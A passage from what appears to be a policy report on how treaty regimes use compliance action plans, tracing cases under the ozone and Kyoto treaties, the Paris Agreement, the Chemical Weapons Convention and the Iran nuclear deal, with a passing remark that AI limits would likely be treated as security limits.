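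The Fund also used shorter grants to monitor countries. By December 2005 it had renewed 17 countries' grants for government ozone offices for one year instead of the usual two, because those countries were in breach of a limit or of their reporting duties. This was a mild measure, but it meant that a country in breach was not treated quite the same as one in good standing, whatever its decision promised.

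From about 2005, the plans make the country's commitments "without prejudice to the operation of the financial mechanism", a phrase absent from Albania's plan. It most naturally means that neither side gives up its position on funding by agreeing to the benchmarks, which could give a country an argument if the money arrives late. Somalia said more directly that its plan depended heavily on the Fund. Albania had $215,060 in 2002 and, according to UNEP, had received approval for about $4.1 million by the end of 2025, though that total covers every generation of gases.

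### Plans that had to be done again

Honduras had committed to cutting its methyl bromide consumption from 412.5 ODP-tonnes in 2002 to 306.1 in 2004, and to complying in 2005, but it reported 340.8 for 2004. Melon farms accounted for more than 99 percent of this. The growers, who had paid for their own field trials of alternatives, had underestimated how long it would take to build greenhouses and train workers to graft seedlings. Honduras conceded that its commitments may have been too ambitious and asked to move its return to compliance to 2008, but did not ask for more money. The Committee forwarded the new benchmarks to the parties, who adopted a revised plan.

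Bosnia and Herzegovina made the same request that year. It had consumed 187.9 ODP-tonnes of CFCs in 2004, above its benchmark of 167, and attributed the excess to what it called reasons peculiar to transition economies. The Committee acknowledged that consumption was falling but kept the existing benchmarks. It did not explain why it treated the two countries differently, though Honduras had given a far more detailed account of what went wrong. Bosnia and Herzegovina later exceeded the CFC limit in 2007 and 2008.

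Armenia came before the parties five times between 2001 and 2006, for different reasons. In 2001 it had not reported its data, and the parties told it in UNEP's *Decision XIII/18* that it could get no aid until it ratified the 1990 amendments. In 2002, according to UNEP's *Decision XIV/31*, it had still not ratified them, and its figures showed that it had exceeded its limits in 2000. Armenia was then under the rules for industrialized countries but had applied to be reclassified as a developing country. A year later it had been reclassified and was within the CFC freeze. UNEP's *Decision XV/27* congratulates it on achieving this without financial help, which was a bit generous because its new limit was much looser.

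Armenia ratified the amendments in November 2003 but was out of compliance again in 2004, when it imported 1.020 ODP-tonnes of methyl bromide against a limit of zero. The government had expected no consumption and learned of the imports only because a consultant was collecting data from flour and wheat producers, who had used up their old stocks the year before. The Committee asked for a plan in 2005 but did not get one. The parties then repeated the request in UNEP's *Decision XVII/25*, with the usual caution.

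When the parties adopted Armenia's plan in 2006, the country's 2005 consumption had already put it back in compliance. The plan's only benchmark was zero consumption from 2007, with no intermediate steps. Its useful part was a promise to license imports by July 2007. According to UNEP's *Decision XVIII/20*, Armenia had said it could not be confident of staying in compliance until it had such a system. A plan can therefore be useful even after the excess consumption has ended, if its cause remains.

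Reclassification also freed Turkmenistan from its 1999 plan, which required it to import no CFCs from 2003 onward. It reported 43.4 ODP-tonnes for 2003 and 58.4 for 2004, explaining that it had no legal power to limit imports. The parties had meanwhile reclassified it as a developing country, which gave it a limit of 18.7 ODP-tonnes for 2005, and the Committee stopped monitoring the old plan.

### Whether a plan legalises a breach

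Albania's limit for 2004 was 41 ODP-tonnes, but the parties agreed to a plan that allowed it to consume 61.2. An obvious objection is that this makes the breach legal. If a country can exceed its limit, submit a schedule and still receive aid, the limit binds only those who choose to obey it, and countries that paid to comply on time look foolish. Lawyers have taken the issue seriously. *Non-Compliance Procedures and Mechanisms and the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Treves, Pineschi and colleagues, 2009) has separate chapters on how such procedures relate to the law of treaties and to states' responsibility for breaches.

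Legally, a benchmark doesn't change the treaty limit, so the finding of non-compliance stands throughout the plan. When the parties revised Guatemala's methyl bromide plan in 2006, they began by recalling that the country had been in non-compliance in 2002, according to UNEP. A breach could also count against a country under other rules. A temporary rule of 2003 let some industrialized countries that had not ratified the newer amendments keep trading HCFCs as if they had, on conditions that included compliance with the older limits. The Committee concluded in December 2005 that Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan did not appear to qualify, because of their CFC breaches. Both countries had plans but had missed their benchmarks, so the example doesn't show what would have happened to a country that was above its limit but on schedule.

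The reply is right about the law, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the Committee's day-to-day work centered on the benchmarks. It praised countries that were ahead of them and asked for explanations from those that fell behind. In Turkmenistan's case, it said explicitly that it had to use the plan to review the country's compliance status for 2003 and 2004. A country that keeps to its schedule has to meet the treaty limit only at the end, and the finding of non-compliance has little effect on it in the meantime.

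But a country that accepts a plan can also have to answer for consumption that the treaty allows. Uruguay's methyl bromide consumption in 2004 was within the treaty's freeze but above the lower limit in its plan, and the Committee noted this "with concern" and asked for a revised plan.

Albania was consuming 69 ODP-tonnes in 2001 and had no licensing system, and nothing the parties wrote in 2003 could have brought it down to 41 by the end of that year. They could have cut off its supplies, but that would have left shops and hospitals unable to repair their refrigerators. Without a cutoff, the realistic alternative to letting Albania exceed its limit under an agreed schedule was that it would exceed the limit with no schedule. This argument is much weaker for a country that could comply but would rather not, and the standard decision does not distinguish between the two cases.

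## Kyoto's two kinds of plan, 2001 to 2025

The ozone treaty's plans require a country to get back under its limit, but not to make up for its excess consumption. The compliance rules that governments wrote for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, were stricter. They required a country that missed its emission target to make up for the excess tonnes, plus an added percentage, and to submit a plan.

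The Protocol gave each participating industrialized country an assigned amount, the total it could emit over a commitment period. The first period ran from 2008 to 2012 and the second from 2013 to 2020. Developing countries had no targets. A country could emit more than its assigned amount if it bought allowances, known as units, from a country that had some to spare, or earned them by paying for projects abroad that cut emissions. At the end of the period, it had to "retire" one unit for every tonne it had emitted by moving the units into an account where nobody could use them again.

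Trading made accurate emissions accounts essential. A country that underestimated its emissions might sell units it needed itself, and the buyer would then use them to cover real emissions. The compliance rules therefore had one kind of plan for countries whose accounts were unreliable and another for countries that had emitted too much.

Governments agreed on the compliance rules in Marrakesh in 2001 and formally adopted them in December 2005, once the Protocol was in force. They appear in *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), from the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention to which the Protocol belongs. The rules set up a Compliance Committee with two branches of ten people each. The facilitative branch gave advice and early warnings. The enforcement branch could find a country in non-compliance and had to apply fixed consequences when it did.

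Kyoto's enforcement branch was stronger than the Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee, which consists of countries and can only recommend. Its members served as individuals and needed legal experience. If they could not reach consensus, they could decide by a three-quarters majority that included most of the members from industrialized countries and most of those from developing ones. Their decisions did not need approval from the yearly assembly of parties. A country could appeal to the assembly only over a missed target, and only by arguing that the branch had denied it due process. The assembly needed a three-quarters majority to override the decision.

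The branch also had better information, because teams of outside experts reviewed each country's reports, sometimes visiting the country, and passed unresolved problems to the Committee.

It remained doubtful whether a country was legally bound to accept the consequences that the enforcement branch "shall apply". Article 18 of the Protocol required an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences, and Saudi Arabia had proposed one. The parties instead adopted the rules by an ordinary decision in 2005 and undertook to consider an amendment by the end of 2007, but they never adopted one.

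### What each plan had to contain

The consequences are in section XV of the rules, where only the plan for a missed target is called a "compliance action plan". The plan for faulty accounts is just called "a plan".

| | Plan for faulty accounts | Plan for a missed target |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Emission inventory, unit registry or reports that break the accounting rules | Emissions above the assigned amount, after counting any units bought |
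| Deadline for submitting it | Three months after the finding, or longer if the branch agrees | The same |
| Contents | Causes, remedies and a timetable | Causes, action to meet the next period's target (mainly through domestic policies) and a timetable |
| Time to carry it out | At most 12 months | At most three years, or until the next period ends if that is sooner |
| Progress reports | "On a regular basis" | Every year |
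| Other consequences | Declaration of non-compliance, and suspension from trading if the fault affects eligibility | Declaration of non-compliance, a deduction from the next assigned amount and a ban on selling units |

Neither kind of plan had to set yearly tonnages like Albania's. A plan for a missed target needed a timetable that let the enforcement branch assess progress each year, but the target covered a whole period, so a country could emit more in one year and less in another. A benchmark in a Kyoto plan could be a date for passing a law or hiring staff.

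The rules for regaining trading rights also differed. A country suspended over its accounts could recover its rights once an expert review found that the problem was resolved, whatever the state of its plan. The plan mattered much more for a country that had missed its target. The branch had to restore that country's right to sell on the basis of the plan and any progress reports, unless it determined that the country had not shown it would meet its next target. In that case, the country had to wait until it had met that target.

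### Greece changes contractors

Greece was the first country to go through the process, because of how it organized its emission inventory. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008), the technical work moved from an outside contractor to the environment ministry in the first half of 2007, and by early 2008 the ministry had passed part of it to a new contractor. Expert reviewers arrived during the first handover. They could not tell who was responsible for what, or how the old team had passed on its knowledge, and they had no chance to meet the new staff. Greece's inventory for 2005 was due on 15 April 2007 but did not arrive until 23 November.

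The reviewers doubted that Greece could keep producing reliable emissions figures. Nobody accused it of emitting too much, which would have been easier to prove or disprove.

The Committee received the case on 31 December 2007. Because it affected Greece's right to trade, the branch used its fast procedure, which takes about 14 weeks. It invited four experts, two of them from the team that had reviewed Greece, and held a hearing on 4 and 5 March 2008. Greece said it had clarified responsibilities and strengthened its staff. The branch accepted that Greece had made progress but still doubted whether the system would survive the next change of contractor. On 6 March it issued a preliminary finding of non-compliance.

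Greece sent a further defence in April, but the branch replied that delivering one inventory on time did not prove that the system worked. The branch confirmed the finding on 17 April, with one member voting against. Greece lost access to emissions trading and to the Protocol's two schemes for earning units from projects. It also had three months to submit a plan showing how it would maintain the system through future handovers and support another visit by reviewers.

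Greece submitted its plan on 16 July, a day before the deadline. The branch considered it almost 12 weeks later, at its meeting of 6 and 7 October, but found too little information in it to complete the assessment. It asked Greece for a revised plan "as early as possible".

The procedure was partly at fault, because it had never specified how a plan should be organized or how quickly the branch should assess it. At the same October meeting, the branch proposed a new rule to fix both problems. A plan would have to cover each required element in a separate section and answer any specific points in the branch's decision. The branch would try to assess the plan within four weeks, and would consider whether it could be expected to solve the problem if carried out. Kyoto thus got a written test for plans after one failure. The Montreal Committee had handled dozens of cases by then and still relied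 on precedent.

Greece recovered its trading rights on 13 November 2008, almost seven months after the final decision.

### Canada fixes its registry in time

Canada's case, which reached the Committee on 14 April 2008, shows how a country could avoid a finding of non-compliance. Every country with a target needed a national registry, an electronic system for holding and transferring units. Canada had none when the reviewers visited, and it still had not connected one to the international system when they published their report. It blamed the delay on procurement, which it had not started until July 2007.

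On 12 June the treaty's secretariat published an independent assessment that found Canada's registry sufficiently compliant, with some minor limitations to correct before it went live. The hearing took place on 14 June, and the next day the branch decided not to proceed. It concluded that Canada had been in non-compliance when the reviewers published their report, but that there was now enough evidence "to avert a finding of non-compliance".

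Canada objected even to that, and in July asked the branch to delete the sentence about the past. It argued that the rules let the branch decide whether a country "is" out of compliance, not whether it was. The branch's chairperson sent word that the case was closed and that Canada could have its objection annexed to the Committee's yearly report, which it did. Kyoto differed from the ozone treaty on this point. The parties to the Montreal Protocol routinely record that a country was in breach in an earlier year, even if it has since complied, while Kyoto's enforcement branch generally gave a country until the day of the decision to correct its accounts.

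That rule gave countries a good reason to hurry. It is less clear that the procedure led Canada to set up its registry, because Canada had begun procuring it nine months before the case reached the Committee. At most, the approaching hearing sped up the last stage.

### The later accounting cases

Between 2009 and 2012 the branch made similar findings against six more countries.

| Country | Fault | Final decision | Case resolved | Months between |
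|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Inventory system | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 7 |
| Croatia | Calculation of assigned amount | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 | 26 |
| Bulgaria | Inventory system | 28 June 2010 | 4 February 2011 | 7 |
| Romania | Inventory system | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 11 |
| Ukraine | Inventory system | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 5 |
| Lithuania | Inventory system | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 10 |
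| Slovakia | Inventory system | 17 August 2012 | 4 July 2013 | 11 |

The median case took ten months, and every case except Croatia's took less than the 12 months the rules allowed for carrying out a plan. Croatia's problem was a legal disagreement, and a plan could do little while the country denied that anything was wrong. It had added 3.5 million tonnes to the 1990 emissions used to calculate its target, relying on an earlier decision under the parent climate convention. The branch held that this decision did not apply to the Protocol. Croatia appealed, then withdrew the appeal in 2011 and corrected its figures.

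The other countries mostly had an administrative problem that a government could fix by hiring people and clarifying who did what. They also had a financial reason to fix it. Industrial output in Eastern Europe had collapsed after 1990, the usual base year for targets, and several of these countries had large surpluses of units to sell. Losing access to the market could cost them money. The speed of these cases is consistent with both the management and the enforcement view, since each country got a plan and had something to gain by carrying it out.

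### Thirteen tonnes for every ten

Missing a target brought a much heavier consequence, but a country had plenty of time to avoid it. After a commitment period ended, experts had to review the emissions for its final year. A country could keep buying units until a hundred days after the date set for completing that review. For the second period, that deadline was 9 September 2023, more than two and a half years after the period ended.

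Suppose a country with an assigned amount of 500 million tonnes emitted 510 million in the first period. It could comply in full by buying 10 million units in the extra time. If it bought only 6 million, its excess would be 4 million. If it bought none, the branch would declare it in non-compliance and deduct 1.3 times the excess, or 13 million tonnes, from its assigned amount for the second period. An assigned amount of 480 million would become 467 million.

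Ten of the 13 million tonnes make up for the excess. The other 3 million work like interest, added because a government would otherwise gain by postponing expensive cuts. If the country repaid the tonnes five years later, the rate would be about 5.4 percent a year. The ban on selling units would also stop the country from selling allowances it needed for the repayment.

An accounting fault could make a target harder to meet, because a country suspended from trading over its inventory or registry could not buy units even in the extra time. A suspended country that needed units therefore had to fix its accounts first, so a plan for faulty accounts mattered more than its contents suggest.

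A deduction of this kind would not have worked for many ozone cases, because a phase-out reduces later allowances to zero and may leave too little to deduct from. Albania's plan let it exceed its CFC limits by 62.9 ODP-tonnes between 2003 and 2005. At Kyoto's rate, the deduction would have been 81.8 tonnes, about twice the 39.1 tonnes that the treaty allowed Albania from 2006 until its limit fell to zero in 2010.

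### Barrett's objections and Canada's exit

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), published before the Protocol entered into force, the economist Scott Barrett argued that the deduction would not deter anyone.

A country could postpone the penalty by also exceeding its reduced allowance in the next period. The only further penalty would be a larger deduction from its allowance in the period after that. At the same rate, an excess of 10 million tonnes would become a deduction of 13 million, then 16.9 million, then about 22 million, without the country cutting anything.

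A country could also bargain the penalty away. Governments agreed on the deduction before they had negotiated the targets for the second period, so a country that expected to lose 13 million tonnes could demand an assigned amount 13 million tonnes larger. The others might give in to keep it in the treaty.

The country would have to carry out the penalty itself by emitting less than its original target allowed, and the rules provided no trade measures or fines if it refused. It could also decline to accept a new target or leave the protocol.

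Canada's target was to bring emissions 6 percent below their 1990 level. By 2011 it was far from meeting that target, and in December the government announced that Canada would withdraw from the Protocol. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in and buying enough units would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and complained that the treaty did not bind the United States or China. Canada gave formal notice on 15 December 2011. Withdrawal takes effect one year after notice, so Canada ceased to be a member 16 days before the first commitment period ended. By the time experts would have reviewed its final emissions, the enforcement branch had no authority over it, so Canada submitted no plan and suffered no deduction.

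Canada's withdrawal is strong evidence for the part of Barrett's argument about escape, but it fits the part about deferral less well. If Canada could roll the debt forward without harm, it could have stayed, emitted more than its target allowed and ignored the consequences. Its decision to leave suggests that its government expected some harm from a formal finding of non-compliance, such as embarrassment or pressure at home to buy units. But the government also objected to the treaty as a whole and might have left anyway.

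A country could also avoid the deduction without leaving the Protocol, by taking no target for the second period. Japan, New Zealand and Russia stayed in but took no second-period targets. If any of them had missed its first target, it would have had no second-period allowance from which to deduct the excess.

The deduction is weakest against the countries that owe the most, because a government decides whether to stay in the treaty after it knows how large its excess will be. The deduction's defenders could reply that most governments do not want to be seen breaking a treaty, and that a fixed rate at least settles what a country owes. This is a fair point about governments that intend to stay, since the rate leaves no room for the kind of bargaining that stretched out the ozone plans.

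### Liechtenstein forgets to retire its units

The enforcement branch's case of 2024 and 2025, which concerned Liechtenstein, did involve an emission target. Liechtenstein held enough units to cover its emissions for the whole second period but failed to retire any of them by the September 2023 deadline.

Only retired units counted under the treaty, so on paper Liechtenstein had emitted about 1.56 million tonnes against an allowance of zero. It did not request a hearing or send a written defence before the branch reached its preliminary finding on 31 October 2024. UNFCCC's *Preliminary Finding on Question of Implementation with Respect to Liechtenstein* (2024) sets out all the consequences of a missed target: the 1.3 deduction, a compliance action plan and suspension of the right to sell units. The branch confirmed them on 4 February 2025.

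Two of these consequences had no practical effect. The branch ordered a deduction from Liechtenstein's assigned amount for the "subsequent commitment period", but there was no third period and so no assigned amount to reduce. The branch gave no figure, but if all of Liechtenstein's emissions counted as excess, the deduction would have been about 2.03 million tonnes, more than the country had emitted in eight years. The rate of 1.3 was also open to question, because the 2005 rules set it for deductions from the second period and left later rates to an amendment, and the branch cited no amendment. The ban on sales also had no effect, because the time for trading had run out. According to a footnote in the preliminary finding, Liechtenstein would not be able to transfer units even after getting its rights back.

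Liechtenstein's *Action plan to address non-compliance with the Kyoto Protocol (Second Commitment Period)* (2025) openly explains the causes of the non-compliance. The post of registry administrator had been vacant for more than five months, so there was no handover. The new team could not log on to the registry and wrongly assumed that the units had already been retired.

The plan listed 12 measures with dates and a status for each. Liechtenstein had doubled its staff for climate work, written operating procedures for the registry and given several people access to it. It was also considering a support contract with Austria. None of the measures cut emissions or needed to. Seven were already complete when Liechtenstein submitted the plan in May 2025, some since late 2023, and most of the rest were continuing tasks such as training. Like Israel's ozone benchmark, these dates came too late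 to put much pressure on anyone.

On 2 June the branch approved the plan, within the four weeks it had set itself after the Greek case. According to UNFCCC's *Decision on Resolution of the Question of Implementation with Respect to Liechtenstein* (2025), the branch found that the plan could be expected "to remedy the non-compliance". The rules set that test for plans about faulty accounts. A plan for a missed target was supposed to show that the country would meet its next target, but Liechtenstein had no next target.

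Liechtenstein could not take the most important step alone, because the International Transaction Log, the central computer system that checked every movement of units, no longer allowed retirements for the second period. Liechtenstein had offered since at least 2024 to retire the units as soon as the system let it, so for months the treaty's deadline prevented the country from correcting its mistake. In June 2025 the branch invited the system's administrator to let Liechtenstein retire 1,558,777 units "on an exceptional basis" (UNFCCC, *Report on the meeting*, 2025) and asked for confirmation by 11 August. Liechtenstein's next progress report came two weeks after that date, and the country retired the units on 9 September, exactly two years after the original deadline.

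The branch closed the case on 22 September 2025, seven and a half months after its final decision, without saying what had become of the deduction. Presumably it lapsed, since the retirement had removed the excess and there was nothing to deduct it from. But the rules don't provide for cancelling a deduction when a country retires its units late, so the branch in effect treated a missed target as an accounting fault. That was sensible, because the country had now retired 1.56 million units to cover its 1.56 million tonnes of emissions, and a deduction of 2 million tonnes would have punished a small administration for a staffing gap.

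The case is therefore poor evidence for how a plan would work when a country has emitted too much. Liechtenstein never had to choose between an expensive cut and a breach. The case does show that a fixed penalty can be badly out of proportion when the breach is only on paper, and that the branch was willing to improvise, much as the Montreal Committee does.

### The Committee runs out of work

Liechtenstein's case was the last before the enforcement branch. When the branch met on 10 September 2025, it saw no need to schedule another meeting and recommended that the parties consider the Committee's future, including "its possible termination", according to UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025). The full Committee also decided that month to schedule no more meetings, though its bureau, made up of the branches' chairs and vice-chairs, can still call one if needed.

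When the parties met in Belém, Brazil, that November, they thanked the Committee for 20 years of work and postponed the question of its future to their November 2026 session, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026). They also set 31 March 2026 as the closing date for the International Transaction Log. Without the log, a country in Liechtenstein's position would have no obvious way to retire its units.

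### What the Paris Agreement kept

The Paris Agreement of 2015, which took over as the main climate treaty, has its own compliance committee, which Article 15 requires to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The detailed rules that the parties adopted in 2018 keep the action plan in a much weaker form. The committee may recommend that a country develop a plan, and may help if the country asks. The rules encourage the country to report on its progress, but they set no three-month deadline, no maximum time for carrying out the plan and no formal test that it must pass. They also drop Kyoto's deduction and its suspension of trading rights.

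The Paris committee also has much less to enforce. Each country chooses its own emission target and must submit a new one every five years, but has no legal duty to achieve it. The committee can, on its own initiative, take up a country's failure to submit a target or a report, but it has no power to act against a country for emitting more than it promised. An action plan under the Paris Agreement therefore resembles Kyoto's plan for faulty accounts, and the agreement has no equivalent of Kyoto's plan for a missed target.

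So far the committee has concentrated on finding out why countries are late. *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025), by the treaties' secretariat, UN Climate Change, reports that 63 countries had answered the committee's questions about their new targets. Four countries took part in the committee's first direct consultations that autumn. The committee also decided to write a guide to the help available for preparing targets and reports.

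The news site Changemakr reported in *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) that 45 countries had still not submitted their new targets, due in February 2025, by the committee's meeting in July 2026. Twelve of them had not answered the committee's repeated requests for an explanation, and the committee's next step was to invite them to a meeting in September.

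## Dated plans and exceeded limits in arms control, 2011 to 2025

Governments would probably treat limits on AI as security limits, and they tend to be less patient about a rival's weapons than about ozone-depleting chemicals. Arms control has used compliance action plans far less than the ozone treaty has. The clearest example is from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members asked the United States, Russia and Libya for dated plans because all three were about to miss the deadline for destroying their stockpiles. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had no such plans, but it is a useful comparison because Iran exceeded its limits twice by accident or carelessness and later on purpose.

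### A deadline the treaty did not allow anyone to extend

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. They could ask for more time, but only up to 29 April 2012. The United States said in its 2006 extension request that it did not expect to finish by the 2012 deadline, according to Asada's *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), so the other members had six years' notice.

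Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects the destruction, said in 2011 that the negotiators had perhaps underestimated the work needed to destroy such stocks safely. In Libya, a heating unit at the disposal station broke down in February 2011, and a UN embargo during that year's uprising blocked the spare part.

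By the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed 90 percent of its Category 1 weapons, the class that includes sarin and mustard gas. The OPCW put Russia at 60 percent and Libya at 54 percent.

The Convention had no procedure like the ozone treaty's for handling a shortfall. Asada, who took part in the last stage of the negotiations, recalls no discussion of such a procedure, perhaps because the negotiators thought that extensions would cover any delay. The Convention let members suspend a country's rights or refer a grave case to the United Nations, but its Executive Council of 41 countries considered neither step viable. The members relied instead on their general power to oversee the Convention.

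### The decision of December 2011

The members adopted their decision on 1 December 2011, five months before the deadline. Under the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), any of the three countries that missed the date had to finish "in the shortest time possible" and submit a detailed plan to the Council immediately after the deadline. The plan had to name a completion date and state, for each existing destruction plant, the types and approximate quantities of weapons that the country would destroy each year. These yearly quantities were benchmarks much like those in an ozone plan.

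Each country had to report and give a closed briefing at every regular session of the Council and at the yearly conference of all members. It also had to pay for the destruction and the inspections. Delegations from the Council would visit the United States and Russia in alternate years, and Libya every two years. They were to meet officials and, if possible, legislators, who vote on the funding.

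The members had much better information than the Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee, because OPCW inspectors were continuously present at working destruction plants and the organisation's head had to report separately on what they found. In 2012 the inspectors spent 7,202 working days at these plants, 62 percent of their inspection time.

In other respects the decision was weaker than an ozone plan. The Council would only "consider and note" the plans, so it had no clear power to reject one for being too slow. The members set no penalty for missing the new date and did not formally find any country in non-compliance. They also accepted in the text that the delays had nothing to do with the three countries' commitment to the treaty.

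The vote was 101 to 1. The Council had earlier approved the decision 39 to 1, with the United States, Russia and Libya all voting for it even though it concerned their own cases, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011). Iran cast the only opposing vote both times. It wanted the members to recognize the situation as non-compliance, report it to the United Nations as a threat to peace, set a very short time limit and call a special conference to review progress.

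Iran's ambassador attacked the United States but did not mention Russia, which had many more chemical weapons left to destroy. Sergey Batsanov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, said the vote seemed to be mostly about the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*. Iran's criticism still had merit, because the deadline was binding and the treaty ruled out any extension. But the other members had little to gain from a formal finding of noncompliance. It would not have sped up destruction, and they needed the United States and Russia to keep admitting inspectors.

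### Eleven years late, and ahead of schedule

All three countries missed the deadline and submitted plans in 2012.

| Country | First planned completion date | Actual completion | Time past the 2012 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | December 2015 | 27 September 2017 | 5 years 5 months |
| Libya | December 2016 | 23 November 2017 | 5 years 7 months |
| United States | September 2023 | 7 July 2023 | 11 years 2 months |

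The United States was the only one to meet its first date, mainly because it had chosen a distant one. For several years, its plan required almost no destruction. It destroyed less than nine tonnes in 2012, and its last two plants were not due to start until December 2015 and April 2020. When it finished, the OPCW (2023) confirmed that no declared stockpile remained in the world.

Russia's first completion date was too optimistic, and some experts had doubted it from the start. In April 2014 a Russian general told a visiting Council delegation that complicated munitions were taking money from the plant at Kizner and that new safety rules had slowed its construction. That December Russia moved its completion date to the end of 2020, as Horner (2015) reports in *Russia Extends Chemical Arms Timetable*. It finished more than three years before the new date, having left itself plenty of room,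 as it had with its early ozone benchmarks. The Council's visits gave the other members several months' warning of the change.

Libya needed the most help. In late 2011 and early 2012 its new government declared weapons that the Gaddafi government had kept secret, and the Council then urged other members to assist. Canada paid for equipment, and Germany and the United States also helped. Libya destroyed the last of its Category 1 weapons in January 2014. In August 2016, as security deteriorated, other countries helped ship about 500 tonnes of its remaining chemicals to Germany, where a specialist plant destroyed them, according to Guterres's *Letter dated 1 February 2018 from the Secretary-General* (2018).

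It is hard to tell how much the plans contributed. All three countries had started destroying their weapons long before 2011. Russia destroyed 4,425 tonnes in 2011 and 4,026 tonnes in 2012, so the new reporting duties did not speed up destruction there at first. The US Congress also set its own deadline, the end of 2023. The plans more certainly helped by letting everyone see how late each country was and why. They also let the members respond to the breach without ignoring it or trying to punish two great powers.

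The plans covered only weapons that countries had declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia completed its plan, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. If Britain was right, Russia had kept a chemical weapons capability that its plan didn't cover.

### Iran's heavy water

In a 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked whether Iran kept to them. One limit was a cap of 130 tonnes on heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a country produce plutonium for bombs.

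Iran first exceeded the cap in February 2016, a month after the deal took effect, with a stock of 130.9 tonnes. It shipped 20 tonnes abroad within about a week. By 25 October the stock was back at 130.0 tonnes, and on 2 November the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, raised concerns with an Iranian vice-president. On 8 November inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016). Iran shipped out 11 tonnes on 19 November, and inspectors verified the shipment at its destination on 6 December.

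The second excess was about 100 kilograms of heavy water, less than a tenth of one percent of the cap. Nobody asked Iran for a compliance plan, which would have taken longer to negotiate than it took to arrange shipment of the surplus. Reuters (2016) called the cap a "soft limit". The deal described 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs and already provided a remedy by requiring Iran to offer any surplus for export. Iran also had buyers, including the United States, which had agreed in April 2016 to buy 32 tonnes.

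### The uranium limits, from 2019

In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal and began restoring its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Iran kept to them for another year. In May 2019 it announced what was almost a compliance action plan in reverse, under which it would abandon the limits in stages, about 60 days apart, unless the remaining parties gave it the economic benefits it had expected. It cited a clause that let a party stop meeting its commitments if others failed to meet theirs.

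| Date | Limit in the deal | Iran's step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | 202.8 kg of enriched uranium | Stock reached 205 kg |
| 8 July 2019 | Enrichment to 3.67 percent | Enriched to about 4.5 percent |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at the underground Fordow site | Began enriching there |
| January 2020 | About 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium | Announced that it would observe no limit on their number |
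| January 2021 | Enrichment to 3.67 percent | Enriched to 20 percent |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 3.67 percent | Enriched to 60 percent |

Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and most of the work of getting there is already done at 60.

Iran said it could reverse all these steps. The United States had made it harder for Iran to dispose of its surplus by threatening sanctions against anyone who took its excess heavy water or swapped its enriched uranium for natural uranium. In November 2019 Iran's heavy water stock exceeded the cap again, reaching 131.5 tonnes.

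Britain, France and Germany tried persuasion first. They set up a payment channel for trade with Iran, but it handled very little. In January 2020 they opened the deal's dispute procedure but did not take it as far as the UN Security Council. From April 2021 negotiators in Vienna worked on a sequence in which Iran would return to its limits as the United States lifted sanctions. This was the closest the parties came to a compliance action plan, though it set out obligations for both sides. The talks broke down in 2022.

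Iran had also reduced the inspectors' access in February 2021, and in 2022 it removed many of their cameras. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked its nuclear sites. This was nearly 49 times the limit. About 441 kilograms of it was enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA.

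On 28 August 2025 the three European governments started the process for restoring UN sanctions. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not satisfy the three governments. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not stop them with a veto. A resolution to keep them lifted got four of the fifteen votes on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay got the same number a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time. Iran, Russia and China declared this invalid, which weakened the sanctions from the start, and Iran did not return to its limits.

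### Why patience worked in some cases

Admitting the excess helped, but it doesn't fully explain why the outcomes differed. Iran was about as open about its uranium in 2019 as about its heavy water in 2016, and announced most of its steps in advance. Libya had hidden some of its weapons for years and still got help, because a new government declared them and let inspectors verify them.

Inspection did more to make waiting safe. The other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could wait eleven years for the United States to finish destroying its declared chemical weapons because inspectors were watching the stockpile shrink. Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew while inspectors saw less of it, so each year of waiting carried more risk.

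Iran could also undo some of its breaches more easily than others. Enriched uranium is no harder to remove than heavy water, which a country can ship abroad, or nerve agent, which it can burn. In December 2015 Iran sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia to get under the deal's limit. But from 2019 its engineers learned to run advanced centrifuges and enrich to 60 percent, and they would keep that knowledge after the uranium was gone. The deal's limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Even a plan that brought every quantity back under its limit would therefore have left Iran closer to a bomb than it was in 2016.

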